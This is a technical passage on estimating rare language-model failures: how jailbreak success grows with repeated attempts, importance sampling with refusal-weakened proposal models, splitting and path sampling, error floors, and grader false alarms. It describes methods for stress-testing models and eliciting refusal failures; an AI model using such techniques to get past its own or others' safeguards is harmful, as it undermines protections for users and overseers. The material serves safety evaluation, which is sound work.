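In the spin-glass model, the assumption about the upper edge follows from a more detailed mechanism. The model also makes the testable prediction that longer adversarial text should turn the power law into an exponential. But a language model writes one token after another from a learned distribution, and nobody can calculate its v or m from the spin glass. The law for Q(k) also follows from the edge assumption without any physics. The spin glass therefore gives a forecaster a reason to expect the law to change under a strong attack, but no estimate of where it will change.

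### A crossover beyond the measured range

The local exponent is the percentage by which Q(k) falls when k rises by 1%. Under Halder and colleagues' law, it equals v + mk. In an invented example with v = 0.5, m = 0.001 and C = 1, the local exponent is 0.5 + 0.001k, so a tester could easily miss the exponential.

| Attempts k | Unbroken if m were zero | Truly unbroken | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
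| 10 | 31.6% | 31.3% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.6 |
| 500 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 0.30% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.000045% | 10.5 |

Up to 100 attempts, the true curve is almost indistinguishable from a power law. At 10,000 attempts, that power law forecasts that 1% of prompts remain unbroken, but the true share is about 5 in 10 million, some 22,000 times lower. Fitting the exponent to the true values at 10 and 100 attempts gives 0.54 and lowers the forecast only to 0.76%.

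The power law suggests that one request in a hundred would withstand 10,000 attempts, when in fact almost none would. The error in the success rate is only one percentage point, 99% instead of practically 100%. This barely affects the average over all requests, but it matters a great deal to a company that relies on its model to refuse the most dangerous requests, if those are also the hardest to break.

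The crossover lies near k = v/m, where the two terms of the local exponent are equal. In the example this is 500 attempts, but a tester needs more attempts than that to recognise it. With 400 prompts, the power law predicts 40 unbroken after 100 attempts and the true law predicts 36, while chance typically moves such counts by about six. After 500 attempts the predictions are 18 and 11, still close enough to confuse. After 2,000 they are 9 and 1. Even the line fitted to the first 100 attempts predicts 7 at that point, so a count of one or two would be good evidence against that line.

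Sending 400 prompts 2,000 times each takes 800,000 answers. If the tester stops sampling each prompt when it first breaks, the total falls to about 21,000, because most prompts break early. The tester can't know in advance how many attempts per prompt are needed, because the crossover depends on m, which the measurement is meant to find. Using more prompts reveals the bend after fewer attempts, but detecting the difference between 10% and 9% after 100 attempts would take about 3,600 prompts, even if the tester already knew C and v.

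### Too few prompts can imitate the crossover

Any finite set of prompts has one that is hardest to break. Once all the others have broken, only the exponential decay for that prompt remains, even if the full population of prompts follows a different law. Biroli argues that this could explain the reported crossover.

Biroli altered 400 harmful requests with random noise, up to 10,000 times each. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share of requests that had not yet broken the model's safeguards began to fall exponentially after roughly 100 attempts, and the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. Biroli then repeated the analysis with random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential decline began later in larger subsets. If every request in the population had a minimum risk, the start of the decline would settle near v/m however many requests the tester added.

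Biroli also disputes the power law itself. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no single request dominated the average up to 5,000 attempts, but the local exponent kept rising, from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Biroli explains this by proposing that −ln p is roughly normally distributed across prompts. Extremely safe prompts would then be rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent would grow slowly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

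This law forecast the unbroken share well when Biroli extended it from 100 attempts to 10,000. Its typical error was a factor of 1.2 for both Qwen models, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' beta distribution. It was also more accurate than the beta distribution with a stricter grader and on prompts that Biroli had left out of the fit. This is the best evidence so far on extrapolating over a hundredfold increase in k, although it comes from small open-weight models and random noise.

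Biroli did not test text that an attacker has optimised, so these results don't refute Halder and colleagues. But a shortage of prompts would produce much the same pattern they found. A strong attack on a weak model quickly breaks all but a few prompts, which leaves an exponential decline, while a stronger model leaves enough prompts unbroken to preserve the slower decline.

The number of prompts still unbroken at the crossover helps distinguish the two explanations. With P prompts, the hardest one dominates Q(k) when Q(k) is about 1/P. In the invented example, 400 prompts following a pure power law would reach this point only after about 160,000 attempts. Exponential decay that begins after 500 attempts, with 11 prompts still unbroken, is therefore unlikely to come from the hardest prompt alone.

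Grading errors can also produce an exponential. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, every prompt appears to have a failure rate of at least 0.001. The measured m is then about 0.001, as in the invented example, even if the model never fails. Something like this happened in Biroli's data. For the 20 hardest requests, a manual check found that only 2 of 97 answers flagged by the main grader alone were harmful. The apparent failure rate of these requests, about 1.4% per answer, came almost entirely from false alarms. Halder and colleagues' automated grader could have had a similar effect, especially if adversarial text led to strange answers that were neither refusals nor useful instructions.

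The choice of grader can matter more than the law used to forecast. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent the same requests repeatedly. The success rate was 100% when every answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when another language model judged the content, and about 42% in an informal check by hand.

Correcting the grader's errors afterwards can bend the curve in the opposite direction. Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling a request once their grader flagged an answer, then reviewed the flagged answers by hand. When they rejected a flag, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not received all its attempts. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the success rate seem to level off. A tester can avoid both distortions by checking each flagged answer before stopping, and by continuing to sample if the flag is false.

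## Checking a forecast with methods that reach the rare event

Every forecast so far extends a curve into a range where the tester has no data. The tester can instead steer the model toward the rare failure and then correct the estimated failure rate for the steering. This method requires no assumption about how the failure rate depends on a control parameter, so it can show when a curve is wrong.

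Such a check can be rough. In the worked example with four measured settings, three curves that fitted the data forecast 38, 3.5 and 0.11 failures per 100,000 answers. An estimate correct to within a factor of three would be enough to choose between them.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, the *proposal*, which fails often. Each failure counts with a weight: the probability that the released model would give that answer, divided by the probability that the proposal would. For one prompt and k sampled answers, the elicitation probability is

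p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

P and Q are the probabilities that the released model and the proposal give to the answer yᵢ, and h(yᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing answer.

Suppose the released model fails once in 10,000 answers, the proposal fails half the time, and every failure has the same weight, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 answers from the proposal, the tester finds about 250 failures, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. The standard error is 4.5% of the estimate. Estimating the rate as precisely by counting the released model's failures would take five million answers.

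Now suppose there are two kinds of failure, and whatever made the proposal unsafe affects only the first:

| Kind of failure | Released model, per 100,000 answers | Proposal, per 100,000 answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 50,000 | 0.00004 |
| Second | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |

About 95% of tests with 500 answers contain no failure of the second kind. They give an estimate of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of 4.5%. In nearly all the other tests, a single answer with a weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 162 in 100,000, about 16 times the true value. The estimates average to the true value over many tests, although hardly any single test gives a correct estimate. A tester can recognise that the high estimate is unreliable because one answer supplies almost all of it, but the low estimate looks reliable.

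Longer answers make the weights more uneven, because each token contributes a factor. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, nine or ten weighted failures provide as much information as one failure would if all weights were equal. If the factors vary independently, an answer four times as long doubles the standard deviation to 3, and about 8,000 weighted failures are needed to provide the same information.

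### Unsafe versions of the model as proposals

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the released model produces them. Every weight would then equal p, so one answer would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build this proposal for a real model, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) approximates it by weakening the direction in the model's activations that leads it to refuse. Two adjustments can then bring the steered model closer to the released one. The first mixes in some of the released model's probabilities at each token, and the second lets the released model finish the answer after a set number of tokens. Each token after the switch contributes a factor of 1 to the answer's weight, which keeps the weights more even. Switching should work well for refusals, which depend mainly on the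 first few tokens.

They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by first sampling answers under many random settings. They then pick the combination that gives the failures in this sample the highest weighted log-probability. A tenth of the requests is enough for this step, and they then use the same proposal for all of them.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models. The models seemed much safer when judged by one answer than by many. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 randomly sampled answers. For most requests, the estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers agreed with the rates measured in those 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, tested with 20 leading but harmless questions for each,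 and needed about 5% of the samples that direct counting did.

According to the paper, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it at that level. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 often produces no failure in 10,000 answers. The comparison left out requests with no failures, so near this rate it includes mostly requests whose counts happened to be high. The paper has no check on estimates below this rate. For example, one table lists a probability of 5 in a trillion that Phi-4 will explain how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, which is too small to confirm by counting. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is zero, which only means that the proposal produced no failure in the sample.

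Small changes in wording matter more than these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. The worst paraphrase of the request to Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 0.15%, and the worst one for Qwen2.5-7B had 14%. Direct sampling confirmed the pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it complied at least once with 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. So an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide even to prompts that mean the same thing.

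They also used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request appeared in both groups in some wording. Forecasting for new kinds of request would be harder.

### Rare tokens with known probabilities

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed a narrower problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). A model reads a random string of tokens and always outputs the most likely next token, and the problem is to estimate how often that will be one particular token. Only the prompt is random, and the "failure" is a single word or piece of a word.

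The problem is far from real misuse, but estimates can be checked against reference values. Wu and Hilton obtained these by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each of eight distributions through tiny models with one, two or four layers. The values are usable down to probabilities of about one in a billion, where the count is about four and the standard error is 48% of that count.

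*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu) describes and retests Wu and Hilton's methods. Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts: they search for prompts that make the target token more likely, then reweight the samples to correct for the search. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no prompt that produces the token, and the estimate is zero.

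A third method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, works with the model's activations just before it chooses a token. It splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This turns 10,000 recorded activations into 100 million artificial ones, some of which produce the rare token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but in the tests they weren't, and it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

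### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

*Splitting*, which engineers also call *subset simulation*, reaches a rare event in stages. If each event E includes the next, rarer one, then

P(Eₘ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(Eₘ given Eₘ₋₁).

Each factor can be large enough to measure. Eshra and colleagues use this in RARETRAP, a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers. They study two ways a model wastes computing power: writing at least 20,000 tokens and repeating itself almost without end.

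One of their tests asked how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would reach 20,000 tokens. It began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of answers had at least 878 tokens. The method then made small random changes to the prompts behind those 100 answers, and kept a change only if the new answer also reached 878 tokens. This gave 900 new samples, so that there were again 1,000. The longest 10% of these had at least 1,719 tokens, and the next round raised the threshold to 8,118. Among the samples above that length, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is

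0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 answers. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six stages and 5,500 answers. If all the samples within a stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and direct counting would need about 18 million answers to match it. The real error is larger, because many samples are slightly changed copies of the same prompt.

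RARETRAP creates its own prompts so that it can make small changes to them. It draws 200 normally distributed numbers and converts them into 40 tokens by looking up the nearest tokens in the vocabulary of a *surrogate*, usually a small open-weight model. A slight change in the numbers changes only some of the tokens. The procedure gives every prompt a definite probability, but that probability is unrelated to what users type. Eshra and colleagues state that their results are reference measurements, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment.

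The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, compared with 0.93% with prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. A comparison between models therefore has to use the same surrogate for all of them. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rates for ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

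The estimates from as few as 200 evaluations mentioned in the paper's abstract are for common events. If at least 20 of the first 200 answers show the behaviour, RARETRAP stops and reports the fraction that do. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models. The other 24 took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

The two frontier models took the same number of stages. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens with a probability of 1.3%, and in nearly all of these cases hidden reasoning used up the token allowance before any visible text appeared. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% of prompts by the fourth stage. A test through a public interface measures the whole service, including such filters.

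Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings, with five runs in each. In every setting, RARETRAP's average estimate lay within the 95% interval from direct sampling. This supports the method for moderately rare events. None of the published estimates is below 2 in 10,000, so the study does not show how well the method would work at one in a million.

Splitting needs intermediate behaviours of increasing severity. Answer length provides them, because an answer of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but a refusal may not be a step towards usable instructions for making a poison. If nearly all answers get the same score, the threshold cannot rise. Something similar happened with Qwen3-14B when prompts came from 100 random numbers instead of 200. The length threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive stages, and the paper gives no estimate for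 that case. Such ties also bias the result. If 30% of samples reach a threshold but the formula counts 10%, the estimate is a third of what it should be.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, but they change the model's activations instead of its prompts. They rank activations by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Each stage keeps the top 40%, so a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages. Their estimates were closer to the true values than those from quadratic logit decomposition, but with more scatter from token to token. The new activations come from a simple distribution fitted to real ones, and some may be impossible for any text to produce.

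Another 2026 paper, *Measuring Nines of Reliability* by Kim and colleagues, applies rare-event estimation to school mathematics problems that models now almost always solve. Eshra and colleagues call it "Five-Nines". Five nines means 99.999% reliability, and direct testing would need about 300,000 answers without a mistake to show it.

### Path sampling

*Path sampling*, which Dorman and colleagues borrowed from physics, changes the answer and leaves the prompt alone. It starts from an ordinary answer, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If φ measures the property of interest, the method accepts the new version with probability

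min(1, exp(b(φ_new − φ_old))).

The bias b sets how strongly the method favours high values of φ. With b = 1, it always accepts a new ending that raises φ, and accepts one that lowers φ by 2 about 14% of the time. After many steps, each answer appears in proportion to its ordinary probability multiplied by exp(bφ).

The tester then has to undo this reweighting. With b = 1, answers with φ = 14 are over-represented by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to answers with φ = 4. If the two are equally common in the biased sample, answers with φ = 14 are about 22,000 times rarer in ordinary use. Direct sampling measures how often φ = 4 occurs, and dividing that frequency by 22,000 gives the probability of φ = 14. In practice, Dorman and colleagues combine samples from many values of b, and samples from neighbouring values have to overlap.

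They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, with one fixed prompt about a rhinoceros. The undesirable outcome was text that is hard to read, measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They also studied answers that the model gave unusually high or low probabilities. For each property, they generated about 400 million tokens by path sampling and as many by direct sampling for comparison.

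The direct sample contained about 4.2 million stories, so it could reveal little about anything rarer than one in a few million. Path sampling reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower. Dorman and colleagues calculated 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, and in the tails these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from direct sampling. But the estimates had not fully settled, and some tail estimates changed by nearly as much as their own value between runs of half length and full length. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude, which would be accurate enough to check most extrapolations.

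Many of the hardest texts were nonsense. In one, a character's name began "Trurururu" and the syllable repeated dozens of times. The formula rates such a long word as difficult, and the model assigns high probability to more repetition once it has started. A method that searches for extreme scores also finds texts that the scoring rule gets wrong. In a safety test, it would collect harmless answers that a grader wrongly flags, so people need to read some of the failures before trusting the estimate.

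Strong bias can also trap the process once it finds a very repetitive text, because nearly every new ending lowers the score and the method rejects it. Dorman and colleagues used longer runs and increased the bias gradually, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

For safety testing, a more serious limit is that φ must vary smoothly. If it is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others, the method gets no guidance until it samples a harmful answer by chance, which takes as long as direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute score, such as the number of words that indicate unsafe content. The estimate will then be good only if harmful answers usually contain those words.

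### How to score an estimator

Which of these methods is most accurate depends on how one counts errors. An estimate that is ten times too low may lead a company to release a dangerous model, while one that is ten times too high may only cause extra work. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito* loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily. For a true probability q and an estimate p̂ it is

q/p̂ − ln(q/p̂) − 1.

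It is infinite when the estimate is zero, a common result for importance sampling. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester in practice would not have those, and propose a score that stays finite:

q^(α−2) ∫ |t − q| (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where the integral runs between the estimate and the true value. The small number ε keeps the penalty for zero finite, and α sets how much worse underestimates are. At α = 1.5, being ten times too high costs as much as being ten times too low. At α = 2 the score is almost the same as Itakura–Saito. For a true probability of one in 10 million, and the ε they used with α = 1.5, the penalties are:

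| Estimate | Squared error of the logarithm | Itakura–Saito | New score, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite | 334 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the score used. At α = 1.5, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the order reversed because quadratic logit decomposition mostly overestimates. A company worried about missing a danger could reasonably prefer a less accurate method that tends to overestimate.

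Any such score requires known probabilities, so a tester can apply it only to failures common enough to measure. Parulekar and Liu chose their method's settings on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 before moving on to rarer ones. A tester can do the same with prompts on which the released model occasionally fails.

### Matching the check to the forecast

The methods differ most in the access they need and in the kinds of failure they can handle:

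| Method | Access needed | Behaviours covered | Lowest probability checked | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a steered model | Model weights | Anything a grader can recognise in answers to a fixed prompt | About 1 in 10,000 | Misses failures that the steered model rarely produces |
| Importance sampling over prompts | Model weights and the probability of each prompt | One chosen token | About 1 in a billion | Returns zero |
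| Quadratic logit decomposition | Activations and output weights | One chosen token | About 1 in a billion | Overestimates |
| Splitting over activations | Activations and output weights | One chosen token | About 1 in a billion | Errors vary widely between tokens |
| Splitting over prompts (RARETRAP) | Prompts and answers only | Behaviours with a scale of severity | No lower than 2 in 10,000 | Gets stuck when many answers have the same score |
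| Path sampling | Ability to continue a partial answer | Properties with a smooth numerical scale | About 1 in a million | Gets trapped in one extreme answer |

The checks that reach rates as low as one in a billion all used tiny models and single tokens. Nobody has yet published a comparison with known rates much below one in 10,000 for harmful answers from a full-sized model.

A forecast from a blend of two models is easy to check with importance sampling, because the tester already has answers from the blend and can calculate their probabilities under the released model. Reweighting them takes little extra computation. But the check is then not independent of the forecast. In the first invented blend, an unrelated flaw made the true rate a hundred times the forecast. A thousand reweighted answers from that blend would have a 99% chance of missing the flaw and appearing to confirm the forecast.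 A proposal made differently, for example by training the model on harmful answers, is more likely to reveal the flaw. A disagreement between the check and the forecast does not prove the curve wrong either, since Logit Path Extrapolation ranked requests more accurately than importance sampling did.

For a forecast over repeated attempts, importance sampling is most useful on the prompts that have not failed in the first hundred answers, because these prompts determine the result. The tester can estimate the failure probability p for each one and average (1 − p)^k, without assuming a beta distribution or a power law.

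A forecast for the worst of many prompts depends on the highest scores and on whether the straight line through them continues. A tester can check these separately. Importance sampling can check the scores, and splitting can check whether the line continues, if the tester applies both methods to the same artificial distribution of prompts. Agreement on that distribution would support extending the line as a forecasting method, but not the forecast it gives for real users.

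If a tester can use only a public interface, splitting over prompts is the most practical choice, and it works best for behaviours such as excessive length. Path sampling suits forecasts for a single prompt when the harm has a natural scale, such as the toxicity of an answer.

Importance sampling is also better at showing that a forecast is too low than that it is too high. Its estimate is never negative and is right on average, so the chance that it is ten or more times too high is at most 10%, but there is no such limit on the chance that it is ten times too low. An estimate far above the forecast therefore means the forecast is probably too low, while one far below it may only mean that the proposal missed failures that account for much of the true rate.

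## Finding out whether the trend has broken

A curve can fit every measured failure rate and still give a badly wrong forecast, because something changes between the lowest measured rate and the target setting. This can happen in three ways:

| What changes | What the tester would see at lower rates | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent drifts, as it can with distance from a threshold or over repeated attempts | The curve bends gradually | Too low or too high |
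| Another cause of failure takes over | The rate falls more slowly or stops falling | Too low |
| The grader's false alarms outnumber the real failures | The measured rate stops falling, but the true rate does not | Too high, if the false alarms enter the fit |

Where importance sampling or splitting cannot reach the rare event, the tester has to look for signs of a break in the measurements themselves.

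### Two error floors at Google

An *error floor* is a level at which a failure rate stops falling because most of the remaining failures have another cause. The best-documented examples come from Google's quantum computers. In a *repetition code*, researchers store one bit in a row of d qubits, the computer's basic units, and repeatedly compare neighbouring qubits to find and correct errors. The stored bit flips only if errors affect about half of the qubits, so the failure rate falls exponentially with d, called the code's distance, as long as errors are rare and independent.

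In *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), Google Quantum AI ran a code of distance 25 for 25 million cycles of error correction. The failure rate was 1.7 in a million per cycle, much higher than the trend at short distances implied. A single burst of errors, which the researchers attributed to a high-energy impact on the chip, had affected 0.15% of the trials. Without those trials, the rate was 0.16 in a million. These rates correspond to about 42 failures in the whole run, only about four of them outside the burst.

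Google then redesigned the qubits to withstand such impacts and ran a code of distance 29 for 20 billion cycles, or 5.5 hours. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that the failure rate fell by a factor of 8.4 for each increase of two in the distance, in a fit to distances from 5 to 11. Beyond a distance of 15, the rate levelled off near one failure in 10 billion cycles. Had the trend held, it would have fallen by another factor of three million between distances 15 and 29. The break in the trend is clear, but the rate at which it levelled off is uncertain, because one in 10 billion amounts to only about two failures in the run.

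To find the cause, the researchers examined the comparisons between qubits around each failure. Normally only scattered comparisons signal an error. In six bursts, about one an hour, many comparisons within a neighbourhood of roughly 30 qubits signalled errors at once, and the disturbance faded over about 400 microseconds. The bursts accounted for all the failures at distance 27 and half of those at distances 21 to 25. Other failures occurred when a single comparison became unreliable for a millisecond or two. The new bursts looked like a different problem from the earlier impacts, which had come about every 10 seconds and taken tens of milliseconds to fade.

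Data at higher error rates did not reveal these bursts. The researchers had tested the scaling law by deliberately adding errors, and it held very well. At distance 15, halving the rate of detected errors cut the failure rate by a factor of 250, close to the 2⁸ = 256 that theory predicts. But each of these runs lasted only 10 million cycles, and a burst occurs about once in three billion, so a run had a 0.3% chance of containing one. The data for short distances came from the same long run and so did include the bursts, but ordinary errors hid their effect. On the fitted line, failures are 70 times as common at distance 11 as at distance 15, where the curve was only starting to bend.

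A year later, *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reported a likely cause. Radiation still hits the redesigned chip, and each impact shifts the frequencies of nearby qubits for about a millisecond. In the old design, a more damaging effect of the same impacts had masked these shifts. Kurilovich and colleagues ran a repetition code for eight hours next to monitoring qubits and recorded 105 bursts. Errors in the code generally rose at the same time as frequency-shift errors in the monitoring qubits, and lasted about as long. They call the shifts a "plausible explanation" for the floor, which is reasonably cautious because the 2024 data contain little information about the mechanism.

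### Rare bad periods

Bursts can also slow the fall of a failure rate without producing a floor. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (Sriram, O'Dea and colleagues, 2025) studies codes in which each time step is "bad" with probability γ. In a bad step, errors are so frequent that the code could not correct them if they stayed that frequent.

The longest run of bad steps causes most of the failures. If a code of length L operates for L steps, it goes through about Lγ^ℓ runs of at least ℓ bad steps. This number drops to one when

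ℓ = ln L / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 1/3, the longest run is about 6 steps when L is 1,000 and about 13 when L is a million. During such a run, the barrier per qubit shrinks exponentially with ℓ. Since ℓ grows only as the logarithm of L, the barrier per qubit shrinks as a power of L, which Sriram and colleagues write as L^−z. The total barrier for L qubits is then proportional to L^(1−z), and

P(failure) ≈ exp(−cL^(1−z)),

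where c is a constant. This is a *stretched exponential*, which falls more slowly than an ordinary one. Suppose the failure rate is one in 1,000 at L = 100, and z is 0.5. An exponential law predicts a rate of one in a trillion at L = 400, but the true rate is about one in a million.

The exponent z grows with the error rate in the bad steps. Once z reaches 1, making the code longer stops helping. In simulations with γ = 1/3, this happened when the error rate in bad steps was about 20%, twice the code's usual threshold. The simulations fit the general account, but Sriram and colleagues call their estimates of z suggestive rather than conclusive.

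The *toric code*, which arranges qubits in two dimensions, does worse. Once the error rate in bad steps exceeds the usual threshold, making the code larger eventually stops helping, however low the error rate is the rest of the time. This result assumes no limit on how long a bad period can last. Sriram and colleagues note that Tan and collaborators, who assumed a maximum length, found such periods fairly harmless. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long bad periods can last as well as how often they occur.

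### Two wordings of an insult

A language model can have a second cause of failure that is always present. A reply to Pernice and Aranguri's work on Logit Path Extrapolation, a method that blends a safe model with an unsafe one, gives a hypothetical example. The safe model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The unsafe model often uses "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon".

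As the unsafe model's share of the blend grows, only the first insult becomes common. A tester who counts insults in the blends and extends the line to the safe model will forecast one insult in a million answers, but the true rate is 11 in a million. For dangerous instructions, the two wordings might be an open answer and one presented as fiction.

### What a good fit cannot exclude

The unrelated flaw in the first invented blend was hard to detect, and a smaller one can be almost impossible to detect. Suppose a failure rate falls exactly exponentially to one in a billion at the target setting, and a flaw adds a constant one in a million at every setting. If all the measured rates are above one in 1,000, the flaw raises each of them by at most 0.1%, but it makes the forecast about a thousand times too low.

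Collecting more data at the same settings would be a very inefficient way to find the flaw. To make a shift of 0.1% twice as large as the standard error, the tester would have to count four million failures, which takes four billion answers at a rate of one in 1,000. At the target setting, three million answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure from the flaw. In general, if the lowest measured rate is p and the flaw adds e to it, finding the flaw takes about 4p/e² answers at the lowest measured setting and 3/e at the target.

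Even with the four billion answers, the tester would still need to know the shape of the curve to within 0.1%, because a slight bend could raise the lowest rate by as much as the flaw would. Even a perfect fit to these data therefore cannot rule out the flaw.

### When the grader creates the floor

A rate can also appear to stop falling because the automated grader, which researchers often call a judge, sometimes flags harmless answers. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

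m = sr + f(1 − r).

For a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, this gives:

| True failure rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% |

The two kinds of error almost cancel in the first row, but in the last row about 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model estimates every day how much of what users see breaks the company's rules. For rare violations, the team there monitors false alarms at least as closely as missed cases.

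Solving the equation for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model graders:

r = (m − f)/(s − f).

Dobi and colleagues apply it when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They estimate s and f by having people label a random sample from the same traffic, because a grader may make more mistakes on risky content than on a convenient test set.

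The correction works poorly when real failures are much rarer than false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains how to certify that a failure rate is below a limit α. The tester compares the measured rate with f + (s − f)α, minus a margin for the uncertainty in m, s and f. With the grader in the table and a limit of one in 100,000, this threshold is 0.1009% before the margin, barely above the 0.1% that a perfect model would score. If the tester has estimated f from 10,000 harmless answers, the estimate's standard error is 0.03 percentage points, about 35 times the gap between those two rates. Even a perfect model would then fail the test about 95% of the time.

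The formula is also unstable when s is close to f, because the denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this, and notes that reusing one estimate of s and f for several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors on all of them. That assumption is risky for a blend, because each setting is in effect a different model and may produce stranger text than the released model. It is safer to estimate the grader's errors separately for each model, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues did in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

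If the grader flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a grader that missed most problems in conversations with AI agents, concludes that without independent human labels, a measured rate of zero does not limit how high the true rate could be.

Recent evidence suggests that graders are not nearly accurate enough to count rare failures unaided. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance when the model, the attack or the topic changed. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated grader had flagged. This left out most of the easy refusals, so accuracy on all answers would be higher. The result is still worrying because a count of rare failures consists entirely of flagged answers. The paper also found that attacks that sample many answers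 per request look more successful than they are because they collect false positives.

Reading every flagged answer is usually less work than correcting the total afterwards. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000 and the grader in the table checks a million answers. It flags about nine real failures and 1,000 harmless answers, which a few people can sort in a day or two. With the formula, people would have to check about 50 million harmless answers to estimate f precisely enough to detect the same rate. Reading the flagged answers does not reveal the failures that the grader missed, so the tester still has to estimate s. That estimate usually comes from settings where failures are common, and it may be wrong if the rare failures look different.

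### Testing the trend

Once people have removed the false alarms, the easiest way to look for a break in the trend is to plot the *local slope*. This is the change in the logarithm of the failure rate between neighbouring settings, divided by the change in the control parameter. If the law is a straight line, the local slope is constant. A gradual change suggests a drifting exponent, and a sudden flattening suggests a second cause of failure.

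This test only detects large effects. Suppose the measured rates are about 10%, 1% and 0.1% at equally spaced settings, with 100 failures at each. A constant extra failure rate must roughly double the lowest rate before the change in slope exceeds two standard errors. Most flaws that affect fewer than one answer in 1,000 would therefore not show up in the plot.

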